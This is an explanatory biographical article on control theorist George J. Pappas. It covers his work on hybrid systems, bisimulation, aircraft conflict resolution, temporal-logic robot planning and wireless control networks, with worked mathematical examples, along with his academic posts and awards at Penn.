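# George J. Pappas: his career from Berkeley to the University of Pennsylvania

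## Training at Rensselaer and Berkeley, and the start of hybrid systems, 1991 to 2000

George J. Pappas is a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania. He works on hybrid systems, which combine quantities that change continuously, such as temperature or position, with discrete switches, such as a software decision. He holds the UPS Foundation Professorship in Penn's Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering. He is also the engineering school's associate dean for research and innovation and directs the Raj and Neera Singh Program in Artificial Intelligence.

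Pappas earned a bachelor's degree in computer and systems engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, in 1991, and a master's in the same subject there in 1992. He then went to the University of California, Berkeley. While a student there, he was also a graduate fellow in Harvard's Division of Applied Sciences in 1994, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's biography of him. A CV published by European Forum Alpbach dates his Berkeley doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences to 1998. Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists Shankar Sastry as his adviser from 1993 to 1998. Sastry co-wrote the papers on abstraction, verification and air traffic that Pappas published in those years, which is consistent with that listing.

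Pappas was among the first people to train in hybrid systems, a field only slightly older than his doctorate. In *Hybrid Systems*, a talk on the field's early years, Alur (2019) described a workshop in the Dutch town of Mook in June 1991, where computer scientists who had learned to reason formally about clocks argued over how to add other continuous quantities. Anil Nerode of Cornell then started a series of meetings, and in April 1998 Berkeley hosted the first workshop in a new annual series, Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control. In the preface to its proceedings, *Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Sastry (1998) explained that the meeting was necessary because hybrid systems need both computer science and control theory (the mathematics of steering a physical process by feedback), and the two communities had largely different languages and methods. Pappas reviewed submissions for that workshop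 and co-wrote two of its papers.

Pappas later explained hybrid systems with an example from aviation in Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (*Engineering prof's research recognized by President Bush*, 2004). A high-level algorithm at the air traffic control center schedules takeoffs and landings, while a low-level one in the autopilot stabilizes the aircraft. Engineers can analyze each alone with well-tested methods, but their combined behavior is harder to analyze.

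### The reactor example

A smaller example shows the mathematics. Pappas used it in June 2003 at a summer school in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, in the opening lecture, *An introduction to hybrid systems theory and applications* (2003). A nuclear reactor has two cooling rods, and its temperature T obeys a different equation depending on which rod is in:

- no rod: dT/dt = 0.1T − 50
- rod 1: dT/dt = 0.1T − 56
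- rod 2: dT/dt = 0.1T − 60

The temperature has to stay between 510 and 550 degrees. The controller inserts a rod at 550 and removes it at 510. It can use only one rod at a time, and it can't reuse a rod until 10 minutes after removing it. Two clocks, y₁ and y₂, measure how long each rod has been out. If the temperature reaches 550 while both clocks read less than 10, the plant has to shut down.

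The model therefore has four discrete states (no rod, rod 1, rod 2, shutdown) and three continuous variables (T, y₁, y₂). Computer scientists call such a model a hybrid automaton. It is a finite diagram of states, each with its own equations, and each arrow between states has a condition for switching and a rule for resetting the variables. At the start, T is 510 and both clocks read 10. The problem is to determine whether the plant can ever reach shutdown.

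Without a rod, the equation is dT/dt = 0.1(T − 500), so the distance above 500 degrees grows exponentially. Going from 510 to 550 multiplies that distance by five, which takes 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 minutes. So whenever the temperature returns to 550, even the most recently removed rod has rested for about 16.1 minutes, and the controller can choose any rod. Shutdown is therefore unreachable, as Pappas also reported from algorithmic verification.

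The result depends on how long each rod must rest after use. If the rest were 20 minutes, the rod used last would not be ready when next needed, and the plant could avoid shutdown only by alternating between the two rods. Rod 2 cools the reactor from 550 to 510 degrees in about 5.9 minutes, so when the rods alternate, rod 1 has two heating periods and one short cooling period to recover, or about 38 minutes. If the rods needed longer than that, the plant could reach shutdown.

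### Infinitely many states

A line of algebra is enough to analyze the reactor because every heating period begins at exactly 510 degrees and ends at exactly 550. Most systems are less regular. A simulation follows one run from one starting point, but a hybrid system has infinitely many of both, so simulation can't check them all. Formal verification requires a mathematical proof that every possible behavior of the model meets a stated requirement. For a model with finitely many states, a computer can find such a proof by exhaustive search, a technique called model checking. A real-valued temperature gives the model infinitely many states, so an exhaustive search would never finish.

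In the third lecture of the course, *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems for verification* (2003), Pappas described a simple-looking class of hybrid systems in which every variable but one is a clock, and the last variable switches between two constant rates without being reset. No algorithm can decide, for every system in this class, whether it can reach a given state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) had worked out the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*

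For decidable problems, the usual method is abstraction, which replaces the system with a simpler model that keeps the properties one wants to check. The strongest guarantee comes from a bisimulation, a relation between two models in which each can match every step of the other. In the definition given by Casagrande (2010) in *Hybrid Automata and Bisimulations*, two related states must carry the same labels, such as "safe" or "shutdown", and whenever one can move to a new state, the other must be able to move to a state related to it. Two models connected by a bisimulation satisfy the same requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time such as "the plant never shuts down". If the infinitely many states of a hybrid system fall into finitely many blocks of related states, a computer can check the blocks and the answer holds for the original system, though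 the blocks keep only the order of events and not their duration.

The procedure for finding the blocks starts with a rough division of the states, for example into safe and unsafe. If some states in a block P can reach another block P′ and others cannot, the procedure splits P into those two groups. It repeats this step until no block needs splitting.

Whether the procedure ever stops is another matter, and Pappas gave a two-variable system on which it does not:

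dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.2x₂

Its trajectories spiral outward from the origin, and each half-turn multiplies the distance from the origin by about 1.87. The plane is first divided into three blocks: the two halves of the horizontal segment from −4 to 4, split at zero, and the rest of the plane. A point on the segment close to 4 never returns to it, a point further in crosses it once more, and the number of later crossings grows without limit toward the origin. Points with different numbers of crossings need separate blocks, so the number of blocks is infinite.

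### O-minimal hybrid systems

Earlier results on finite bisimulations covered systems with very simple motion, above all timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* (Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry, 2000) showed that a much richer class of systems also has finite bisimulations. The journal received the manuscript in June 1998, the year Pappas earned his doctorate.

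The key idea, o-minimality (short for "order-minimality"), comes from mathematical logic. It applies to theories of the real numbers written in a formal language, for example one with addition, multiplication and the order relation. Such a theory is o-minimal if every set of real numbers that a formula in the language can describe is a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomial inequalities satisfy this condition because a polynomial has finitely many roots. Allowing sine on the whole real line violates it, since sin x = 0 at infinitely many separate points. O-minimality thus rules out the endless recrossing that makes the procedure fail on the spiral.

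A hybrid system is o-minimal if it meets two conditions. First, within each discrete state, a single o-minimal theory must be able to describe all the relevant sets and the flow, meaning the solutions of the differential equation. Second, every discrete switch must reset the continuous variables to a set that does not depend on their values before the switch. Lafferriere and colleagues proved that every such system has a finite bisimulation.

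The second condition ensures that nothing carries over from before a switch, so one can treat each discrete state separately and look for a finite division of its continuous flow alone. Brihaye, Michaux and colleagues later used the same decoupling to prove a more general theorem that includes this one. The first condition allows many realistic kinds of dynamics. Linear systems meet it if their eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether solutions grow, decay or oscillate, are all real or all purely imaginary. In the imaginary case, the motion repeats, so a single period is enough to describe it. Systems with spiral solutions don't meet the condition because they combine growth or decay with oscillation.

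The theorem does not guarantee that a finite bisimulation can be computed, even when one exists. As Casagrande notes, computability is guaranteed only if the underlying theory is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether each formula in it is true. Alfred Tarski had proved decidability for the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. In 2003 Pappas still put a question mark against the theory that also includes the exponential function, which most linear differential equations need.

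For some of these equations, a substitution removes the exponential from the solution. If dx/dt = 2x, for example, the states that can reach x = 5 are x = 5e^(−2t) for t ≥ 0. Substituting s for e^(−t) gives x = 5s² with 0 < s ≤ 1, and Tarski's method then eliminates s and leaves 0 < x ≤ 5. The same substitution works for linear systems with rational coefficients, diagonalizable matrices and rational eigenvalues, and a similar one covers purely imaginary eigenvalues of rational size. Systems with nilpotent matrices (some power of the matrix is zero) have polynomial solutions and need no substitution. In all three cases the bisimulation is computable as well as finite, provided that the sets in the model have polynomial descriptions and every switch still resets the variables.

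That last requirement is so strict that the theorem does not cover the reactor example Pappas taught with. When rod 1 comes out, y₁ returns to zero but y₂ keeps running, and the model depends on y₂ doing so. Later researchers relaxed the rule on resets but added other restrictions. Casagrande describes a class called STORMED, in which variables may keep their values across a switch, but the system as a whole must keep advancing in one direction.

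### Aircraft conflict resolution

The main application at Berkeley was air traffic. In the 1990s the aviation community was working toward "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds instead of following fixed airways. A person or an algorithm would still have to keep the aircraft apart, and the collision-avoidance system then in use gave pilots advice that no one had formally verified. In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998) set out to compute provably safe maneuvers.

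Each aircraft sits inside a protected cylinder with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles, so two aircraft at the same altitude are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles of each other. Claire Tomlin, then also at Berkeley, and her co-authors treated the encounter as a game. The first aircraft can change its speed or rate of turn. The second aircraft's actions are unknown, so the analysis assumes the worst case, in which it tries to cause a conflict. A position is unsafe if the second aircraft has a course of action that leads to a conflict whatever the first one does.

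To find the unsafe positions, they worked backward in time from the conflict itself. Let x stand for the position and heading of the second aircraft relative to the first, with xᵣ and yᵣ as the two position coordinates. A function J(x, t) starts at t = 0 as xᵣ² + yᵣ² − 5², which is negative exactly when the aircraft are too close, and for earlier times it follows

−∂J/∂t = min{0, H(x, ∂J/∂x)}

Here H is the rate at which J changes along the flight path when the first aircraft does its best to raise J and the second its best to lower it. Positions where J is negative are unsafe. Taking the minimum with zero ensures that a position that is unsafe at one time is also unsafe at all earlier times.

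The result is both a map of the unsafe set and a rule for flying. Outside the unsafe set, the pilot may do anything, including saving fuel. On its edge, only one action keeps the aircraft safe. When the aircraft can change only their speeds, that action is to fly as slowly as possible if the other aircraft is ahead and as fast as possible if it is behind.

Tomlin and colleagues studied a sidestep of the kind that air traffic controllers already use. The aircraft cruise until they are a set distance apart, turn, fly until each has moved far enough sideways, resume their original headings, and later reverse the sidestep. The researchers modeled the maneuver as a hybrid automaton, with four discrete states (cruise, left, straight, right) and continuous motion within each. For two aircraft on perpendicular courses, with turns of 45 degrees to either side, the backward computation converged after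 three iterations when the switching distances were well chosen. The option of turning made many positions safe that were unsafe for an aircraft that kept cruising, but some stayed unsafe whatever the aircraft did.

"Provably safe" applies to a simplified model in which both aircraft fly at one altitude and turn at the same instant, and the equations leave out lift and drag. The function J can also develop sudden jumps, which the method did not yet handle. The backward computation is not guaranteed to stop in general, because the motion is nonlinear and the o-minimal theorem does not apply. By 2003 Pappas had reported a partial connection between the two lines of work. For certain linear games with real eigenvalues, the best strategies switch only a bounded number of times, so an algorithm can compute exactly which positions each side wins from.

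In 1999, Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department gave Pappas its Eli Jury Award for excellence in systems research. That summer he moved to Penn as a postdoctoral researcher with Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist who had co-invented timed automata. Alur's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates the position from August 1999 to February 2000. Penn hired Pappas as an assistant professor in 2000. That July he, Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Gerardo Lafferriere published *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (2000), a survey that brought the computer scientists' decidable classes and the o-minimal class into one framework. In every class they covered, obtaining a finite model requires restricting either the continuous motion, as with clocks, or the discrete switches, as with forced resets.

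## Early research, students and awards at Penn, 2000 to 2010

The European Forum Alpbach CV lists Pappas as an assistant professor at Penn from 2000 to 2004, an associate professor from 2004 to 2007 and a full professor from 2007. He was in the Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering and held secondary appointments in computer science and mechanical engineering, which suited a field split between disciplines. He told The Daily Pennsylvanian in 2004 that "one has to live across departments."

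From 2002 to 2007 the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded his project "Hierarchical Abstractions of Hybrid Systems". According to the grant's abstract, which Academic Tree reproduces, existing methods for analyzing hybrid systems worked only on small examples because larger ones were too complex. Software engineers and control engineers deal with complexity by working in layers. In air traffic, for example, steering one aircraft takes a detailed physical model, but a much simpler one is enough to coordinate many. For hybrid systems, nobody had a general method for deciding what a higher layer could safely leave out.

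Pappas proposed to extract simpler models from a given class of hybrid models while preserving a given class of properties. He planned to develop robust versions of bisimulation for purely continuous systems, then combine them with the existing versions for discrete systems.

The grant also included a teaching plan. Most undergraduates knew either discrete or continuous mathematics well, but not both, so Pappas proposed a cross-departmental course on embedded systems (computers built into physical devices). He also planned new graduate courses on reducing complexity with methods from both control theory and computer science. By 2004 he was building flying robots to demonstrate the ideas at Penn's General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception (GRASP) Laboratory.

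Sources disagree on whether this project won him a presidential award in 2002 or 2004. The award began in 2002 as a CAREER award, an NSF grant for early-career faculty, worth $375,000 according to Penn Today's *Penn Engineer, George Pappas, Honored with Presidential Early Career Award*. In May 2004 the NSF converted it to a Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), for which federal agencies nominate researchers they already fund. The White House announced the 2002 awards on May 4, 2004, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *White House Announces Awards for Early Career Scientists and Engineers* (2004). The NSF's page on Pappas therefore gives the year as 2002, while the IEEE Control Systems Society gives 2004.

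The conversion brought prestige but no additional money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the agency's *President Bush Names 20 Promising, Young Scientists and Engineers to Receive Awards* (2004). Pappas was one of 57 recipients, 20 of whom the NSF supported. Those 20 made up slightly more than 5 percent of the researchers who had won the NSF's CAREER awards in 2002.

### Approximate bisimulation

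Pappas carried out the first part of the plan with Antoine Girard, whom he listed as a postdoctoral researcher in *Verification of hybrid systems*, the slides for a September 2004 summer school in Patras, Greece. The obstacle was that an exact bisimulation requires two models to produce identical outputs at every step. This requirement is reasonable for software, but in a model of a physical system, a small change in one coefficient can break the match, and a modeler can leave out very little detail.

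The remedy, from Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, was to let the outputs differ by a fixed amount. Suppose that each state q of a model has an output H(q), and that d measures the distance between outputs. A relation between the states of two models is an approximate bisimulation with precision δ if every related pair of states (q₁, q₂) meets three conditions:

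- The outputs are close: d(H₁(q₁), H₂(q₂)) ≤ δ.
- Whenever the first model can move from q₁ to a new state, the second can make a move with the same label from q₂ to a state related to it.
- The same holds with the two models exchanged.

For a continuous system, the label is the elapsed time, so both models must move for the same amount of time. The two models are approximately bisimilar if, in addition, every starting state of each is related to some starting state of the other.

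When δ is zero, the definition becomes the exact one. If one model is within δ of a second, and the second is within δ′ of a third, then the first is within δ + δ′ of the third. The smallest possible δ therefore works as a distance between models, and an engineer can simplify a system in several stages while keeping track of the total error.

Every output the original system can reach therefore lies within δ of an output the simpler model can reach. If the simpler model always stays more than δ away from the unsafe outputs, the original system is safe. If the simpler model comes closer than that, the check is inconclusive and the engineer needs a more detailed model.

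Computing the smallest δ exactly means solving a game in which one model moves and the other must follow, which is often too hard for continuous systems. Girard and Pappas therefore introduced bisimulation functions. A bisimulation function assigns each pair of states a number at least as large as the distance between their outputs. Whichever model moves, the other must have a response that keeps this number from growing. These functions resemble the Lyapunov functions that control theorists use to prove that a system is stable. Any bisimulation function gives a valid error bound, though not always the smallest one.

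A thermometer in a cooling room makes a simple example. The room's temperature x starts between 18 and 22 degrees and drifts toward 15. The thermometer has an error e of at most 0.5 degrees at the start, which then dies away:

dx/dt = −0.2(x − 15), de/dt = −e, reading = x + e

The simpler model drops the error and has one variable, z, with dz/dt = −0.2(z − 15) and the same starting range. The two models are not exactly bisimilar, because their readings differ. But the function V = |x − z| + |e| is never smaller than the difference between the readings, and both of its terms shrink over time. If z starts at the same value as x, V is at most 0.5, so the models are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.5. The simpler model never exceeds 22 degrees, so the thermometer never reads more than 22.5 and an alarm set to 23 will not go off.

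Girard and Pappas tested the method on a linear system with 100 dimensions. Six were unstable, meaning that motion along them grows, and the researchers chose the dynamics of the other 94 at random. Computing every state the full system could reach took 51 seconds on a 700 MHz Pentium 3. A model with only the six unstable dimensions took less than a second, but its error bound was too large to show that the system was safe. With a ten-dimensional model, they proved safety in about 4 seconds, including the time to calculate the error bound. The example favored the method because the system was linear, had no random disturbances and had 94 dimensions whose effects faded without any control.

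It also showed that safer systems are easier to verify. The six-dimensional model might have been enough if the system had stayed farther from the unsafe set.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2007) described MATISSE, a Matlab toolbox that automated the calculation for linear systems with constraints. Girard and other researchers also used the definition to replace continuous systems with symbolic models, whose states a computer can handle as discrete symbols. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) did this for nonlinear control, and *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) did it for systems that switch between several kinds of motion. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) extended the definition to let the inputs of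 the two models differ as well as their outputs, with the 2007 version as a special case.

Error bounds can also make simulation more informative, because if neighboring runs stay close together, one simulated run gives information about all of them. In 2007 Pappas and Insup Lee, a Penn computer scientist, began an NSF project on this idea, "Robust Testing by Testing Robustness of Embedded Systems". For each test they wanted to compute how far a run could vary without changing the result, so that one test would cover every run within that distance.

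In the thermometer example, one simulation is enough. A run of the simpler model from 20 degrees stays at least 3 degrees below the alarm. The thermometer's error can reduce that margin by up to 0.5 degrees, which leaves 2.5. Any two runs of the room's temperature move closer together, so this simulation covers every start within 2.5 degrees of 20, which includes the whole range from 18 to 22.

### Robot planning from temporal logic

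Besides verifying existing controllers, Pappas worked on synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a controller that meets a given requirement. Control theory traditionally used requirements such as "reach this point" or "remain stable", which can't express the order of several tasks. Temporal logic can, but computer scientists had mostly used it to check purely discrete systems. A separate NSF grant funded work on controllers that satisfy temporal logic requirements from 2003 to 2006.

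Two of his doctoral students, Georgios Fainekos and Hadas Kress-Gazit, applied the idea to robots. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (2005), which they wrote with Pappas, presents a method that divides a robot's surroundings into a finite number of regions, finds a sequence of regions that satisfies a given formula, and turns that sequence into continuous motion.

Four square rooms, each one meter wide, are enough to show how this works. They form a larger square, with A at the bottom left, B at the top left, C at the top right and D at the bottom right. The boundaries between them are lines on the floor, so the robot can cross anywhere. It starts in A, and its task is to visit B, then C, and never enter D. In temporal logic this is

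◇(B ∧ ◇C) ∧ □¬D

where ◇ means "eventually", □ means "always", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The robot has infinitely many possible positions, but the abstraction has only four states, one for each room, with moves between rooms that share a side. A model checker can search this abstraction for a plan. One way is to have it try to prove that no sequence of rooms satisfies the formula. If some sequence does, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and that sequence is the plan. Here it is A, B, then C forever. If the task were to reach C before B while still avoiding D, the search would show that no plan exists, because every route from A to C that avoids D goes through B.

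The last step is to find a controller for each move. With the bottom left corner of A as the origin, and distances in meters, these velocities carry out the plan:

- in A: dx/dt = 0.5 − x, dy/dt = 1
- in B: dx/dt = 1, dy/dt = 1.5 − y
- in C: dx/dt = 1.5 − x, dy/dt = 1.5 − y

In A the robot moves up at one meter per second, so it reaches B within a second. Its sideways motion always points toward the middle of the room, which keeps it out of D. The controller in B takes it into C in the same way, and the last one brings it to the center of C and keeps it there. Each controller works from every point where the robot might enter the room, so a plan made for four states also holds for infinitely many positions.

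In *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning* (2005), the same three researchers used a Büchi automaton to choose between the controllers. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an endless sequence of events and determines whether it satisfies a formula. Here it would record whether the robot still has to visit B, still has to visit C, or has done both, and switch controllers accordingly, which makes the complete system hybrid.

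The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. According to a wiki note at Fordham University, the early method treated the robot as a point on a plane whose velocity the controller sets directly. The robot also had no sensors, so it could not respond to anything it encountered.

*Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) added sensors, for tasks such as search and rescue. The user now also specifies a class of admissible environments, meaning what the surroundings may do. For example, a robot might have to search rooms B and C for a missing person and stop when it finds the person, assuming he or she is in one of them. The algorithm then looks for a strategy that succeeds in every environment the assumptions allow, much as the aircraft analysis at Berkeley had accounted for anything the other aircraft might do.

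Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas gave the fuller account in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009). They restricted the requirements to a fragment of linear temporal logic; for the full logic, the time needed to find such a strategy can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Their guarantee depends on the robot model and the assumptions about the environment. If the missing person is in D, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. Similarly, if the camera fails to detect the person, the robot would carry on past them, because the strategy responds to the sensor's reading.

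Approximation helped with another weakness, the assumption that a robot can change its velocity instantly. Real robots have mass and need time to speed up or turn. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues kept the simple model for planning and designed a controller that makes the real robot follow it with a bounded error. They then tightened the temporal logic requirement to allow for that error.

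In the four-room example, if the error can reach 10 centimeters, the planned path must stay at least that far from D. The velocities above no longer guarantee this. A robot that enters B 10 centimeters from the room's right edge would cross into C only about 5 centimeters from D's corner. The planner would have to send it farther up before turning it right.

### Collaborators and trainees

Pappas did much of this work with Penn faculty from several departments. He worked with Rajeev Alur, Lee and the roboticist Vijay Kumar on Charon, a programming language for modeling, simulating and analyzing hybrid systems. *Hierarchical Hybrid Modeling of Embedded Systems* (Alur 2001) introduced the problem of modeling such systems through the example of legged robots that chase a ball. Their programmers had to decide when a robot should attack or defend, as well as how it should process images and move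 its legs. *Hierarchical Modeling and Analysis of Embedded Systems* (2003), which came out of this collaboration, has ten authors, including all four professors.

They also applied hybrid models to biology. In his 2003 summer school lecture, Pappas used Charon to model *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that produces light when enough of its kind are nearby. In the model, genes switch on and off while protein concentrations change continuously. Alur and Pappas brought the Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control workshop to Philadelphia in March 2004 and edited its proceedings.

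Kumar directed the GRASP Lab in 2004, and Pappas later held the same post. *George Pappas*, a notice in Penn's official journal, Almanac, about his new appointment in January 2008, called him a former director. Kumar and Pappas also worked together on robots for emergency response. With Ali Jadbabaie and the postdoctoral researcher Herbert Tanner, Pappas studied flocking, which is how a group of robots can come to move together when each responds only to its neighbors.

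Tanner, who was at Penn by June 2003, had also worked with Pappas on abstractions of linear systems with constraints. Paulo Tabuada, a postdoctoral researcher from 2002 to 2003, did some of the early work behind the robot planning research. He and Pappas proved in 2003 that an algorithm can check linear temporal logic requirements for controllable linear systems, those whose inputs can steer them from any state to any other. In *Compositional abstractions of hybrid control systems*, they and Pedro Lima showed how to build abstractions of the parts of a hybrid system and then combine those abstractions.

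Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Michael Zavlanos all finished their doctorates in 2008, according to Academic Tree. Zavlanos worked on keeping teams of mobile robots in communication as they move. ResearchGate's undated page for *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning* lists Fainekos at Arizona State University and Kress-Gazit at Cornell.

In 2009 Pappas became a fellow of the IEEE, the international engineering society, and its Control Systems Society gave him the George S. Axelby Outstanding Paper Award. The award goes to a recent paper in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, and the winner was most likely his May 2007 paper with Girard on approximation metrics. In 2010 the Control Systems Society also gave him its Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize.

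## Deputy dean and department chair, 2008 to 2024

Before he joined the dean's office, Pappas directed the GRASP Lab, which the computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy founded in 1979. He was its director in February 2007, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *For R2D2 or T-800 lovers, a new degree awaits* (2007). He held the post sometime between 2004, when Kumar was director, and the start of 2008.

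The new degree was a master's in robotics, which GRASP would run from the fall of 2007. Students took ten courses from three departments and could add a thesis. Only Carnegie Mellon University already had such a program. Pappas also led a four-year research project with Jadbabaie, Kumar and Daniel Koditschek that applied methods from topology and geometry to sensor networks. DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, paid about $1 million for it, according to the *GRASP Newsletter* (2006).

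On January 1, 2008, Pappas succeeded Susan Davidson as deputy dean of the engineering school. Almanac gave the title as "Deputy Dean", while the IEEE Control Systems Society calls him deputy dean for research and dates the post from 2008 to 2012. The longer title fits the way the school divided the work, since by March 2012 it also had a deputy dean for education, Kumar (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Engineering professor developing 'quadrotors'*, 2012).

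Almanac's notice did not specify what Pappas would decide, and it is hard to credit him with particular results. In 2008, his first year in office, the school received two robotics grants totaling nearly $30 million from the Army Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2020), which reported the sum, did not link the grants to him.

Pappas became chair of the Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering in 2012. He held the post for nearly 12 years and had left it by February 2024, according to *George Pappas Elected to the National Academy of Engineering* (Wojcik, 2024).

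Penn Electrical and Systems Engineering's *Faculty Committees and Leadership* describes the chair's role in 2025–26, after Pappas's term. The chair discussed the best job applicants with the faculty committee that had reviewed them, but couldn't change the curriculum without the full faculty's approval. The arrangements may have been different when Pappas was chair.

The department was growing when his term ended. In September 2023, the University of Pennsylvania's *ESE Tenured or Tenure-track Faculty Positions, 2023* announced an "aggressive hiring effort" at all levels, as part of a $750 million investment in science, engineering and medicine. Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department named Pappas a distinguished alumnus in 2021, partly for "leadership in setting strategic directions for [electrical and computer engineering] departments." Almanac printed the citation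 but gave no examples of those directions.

Pappas has also held two endowed professorships. He became Joseph Moore Professor in 2008, according to the European Forum Alpbach CV, and still had that title in October 2017. Between then and September 2019, he became UPS Foundation Professor of Transportation. The roboticist Daniel Lee had taken up the UPS chair in July 2015. It supports "studies of transportation management as enabled by technology", according to Almanac's *UPS Foundation Professor*.

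The old titles have outlived the posts. In August 2025 the GRASP Lab website still listed Pappas as Joseph Moore Professor and department chair.

### The PRECISE Center

Penn established the PRECISE Center (Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering) in September 2008, during Pappas's first year as deputy dean. The center brings together computer scientists and electrical engineers who work on cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems, such as aircraft, self-driving cars and medical devices, controlled by networked computers.

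Pappas belongs to the PRECISE Center, but Penn's publications do not support the claim that he was its co-director. Insup Lee signs *Welcome to PRECISE!* as director, and Penn Engineering has called him "the founder and director". An undated brochure from the center lists Pappas as one of ten "pioneers", and the Alpbach CV lists the center under his memberships. The center's announcement *George Pappas Elected to the National Academy of Engineering* (2024) calls him a "PRECISE faculty member".

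Medical devices are a large part of the center's work. According to its brochure, the US Food and Drug Administration recorded nearly 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from device failures between 1985 and 2005. PRECISE researchers model devices such as pacemakers and infusion pumps to test and verify the software before a patient depends on it. Others work on car software, energy-saving schedules for heating and cooling buildings, and wireless control for refineries and factories.

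By its fifteenth anniversary the center had received more than $60 million in outside grants and supported an average of more than 40 doctoral students a year, according to Penn Engineering's *The PRECISE Center Turns 15* (2023). The center also started a master's program in embedded systems. The article lists Charon among the center's notable systems, although Pappas, Alur, Lee and Kumar were publishing on that language years before PRECISE existed.

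### The Wireless Control Network

Pappas continued to do research while in office. One project, on wireless control, began while he was deputy dean and continued after he became chair.

Large industrial plants have traditionally used cables to connect their sensors to the actuators, the valves and motors that act on the process. Cables are expensive, and some places are hard or dangerous to reach. Radio avoids the wiring, but messages get lost or arrive late. In the usual wireless design, small battery-powered nodes relay measurements to one dedicated controller, which calculates a command and sends it back through the network. If that controller fails, nothing controls the plant. Engineers also have to schedule every transmission so the round trip finishes in time, which is difficult when each message takes several hops.

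Miroslav Pajic, then a student at Penn, worked with Pappas, Shreyas Sundaram and Rahul Mangharam on a design with no dedicated controller. They first presented it with Jerome Le Ny at a 2010 conference. The main account is *The Wireless Control Network* (Pajic, Sundaram and colleagues, 2011).

Each node i stores one number, zᵢ. At every time step k it replaces that number with a weighted sum of its own value, the values of the nodes it can hear, and the readings yⱼ of any sensors it can hear:

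zᵢ[k+1] = wᵢᵢzᵢ[k] + Σ wᵢⱼzⱼ[k] + Σ hᵢⱼyⱼ[k]

Each actuator applies a weighted sum of the values it receives, uᵢ[k] = Σ gᵢⱼzⱼ[k]. The designer chooses the weights w, h and g in advance, and the nodes only multiply and add.

Two nodes are enough to see how this controls a plant. Suppose that x is the amount by which a temperature differs from its target, and that it doubles at every step if nothing intervenes. Node 1 hears the sensor and node 2. Node 2 hears only node 1, and the actuator hears only node 2. These weights work:

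- plant: x[k+1] = 2x[k] + u[k]
- node 1: z₁[k+1] = x[k] − z₁[k] − 3z₂[k]
- node 2: z₂[k+1] = z₁[k] − z₂[k]
- actuator: u[k] = −8z₂[k]

If the temperature starts one degree too high and both nodes start at zero, the values are:

| Step | x | z₁ | z₂ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error doubles twice while the measurement travels through the network, and then the actuator cancels it exactly. The same weights bring any other starting values to zero within three steps. Neither node computes the command alone.

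For a larger network, the designer collects the weights into matrices W, H and G. If the plant follows x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k] and its sensors read y[k] = Cx[k], then plant and network together form one linear system:

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + BGz[k]

z[k+1] = HCx[k] + Wz[k]

The combined system is stable if all its eigenvalues have absolute value less than 1. In the two-node example they are all zero, so the error disappears completely instead of just shrinking. In general the weights are hard to find, because a weight must be zero wherever one device can't receive another's signal. Pajic and colleagues adapted existing numerical algorithms to search for weights under that restriction.

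Messages can also be lost. Suppose the actuator misses node 2's message at step 2 and does nothing. The error grows to 8 while both nodes return to zero. The cycle then starts again, and the error goes to 16, 32 and then 0. The system recovers from one loss, but frequent losses could let the error grow faster than the network removes it. The 2011 paper therefore gives a way to choose weights that keep the system stable on average (in mean square) when messages drop out at random.

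The method needs little from the hardware. If each value takes 16 bits, a node adds two bytes to a message it may already be sending. The nodes Pajic and colleagues had in mind typically had an 8-bit or 16-bit processor and at most 16 kilobytes of memory. Scheduling is easier too, because each node transmits once per time step and the only rule is that nodes within range of each other must not transmit at the same time. The nodes do need roughly synchronized clocks. A plant that already has a dedicated controller could use the method as a backup.

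Whether suitable weights exist depends partly on the network's layout. In *Topological conditions for in-network stabilization of dynamical systems* (2013), Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues proved that a network can stabilize a plant if the network's connectivity is larger than the geometric multiplicity of every unstable eigenvalue. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network. Geometric multiplicity is the number of independent ways the plant's state can grow at the same rate. For example, if two separate tanks both have errors that double at every step, the multiplicity is two, so a network that stays connected after losing any two nodes is good enough.

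The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two-node network above works, but it doesn't meet the condition because its connectivity and the multiplicity are both one.

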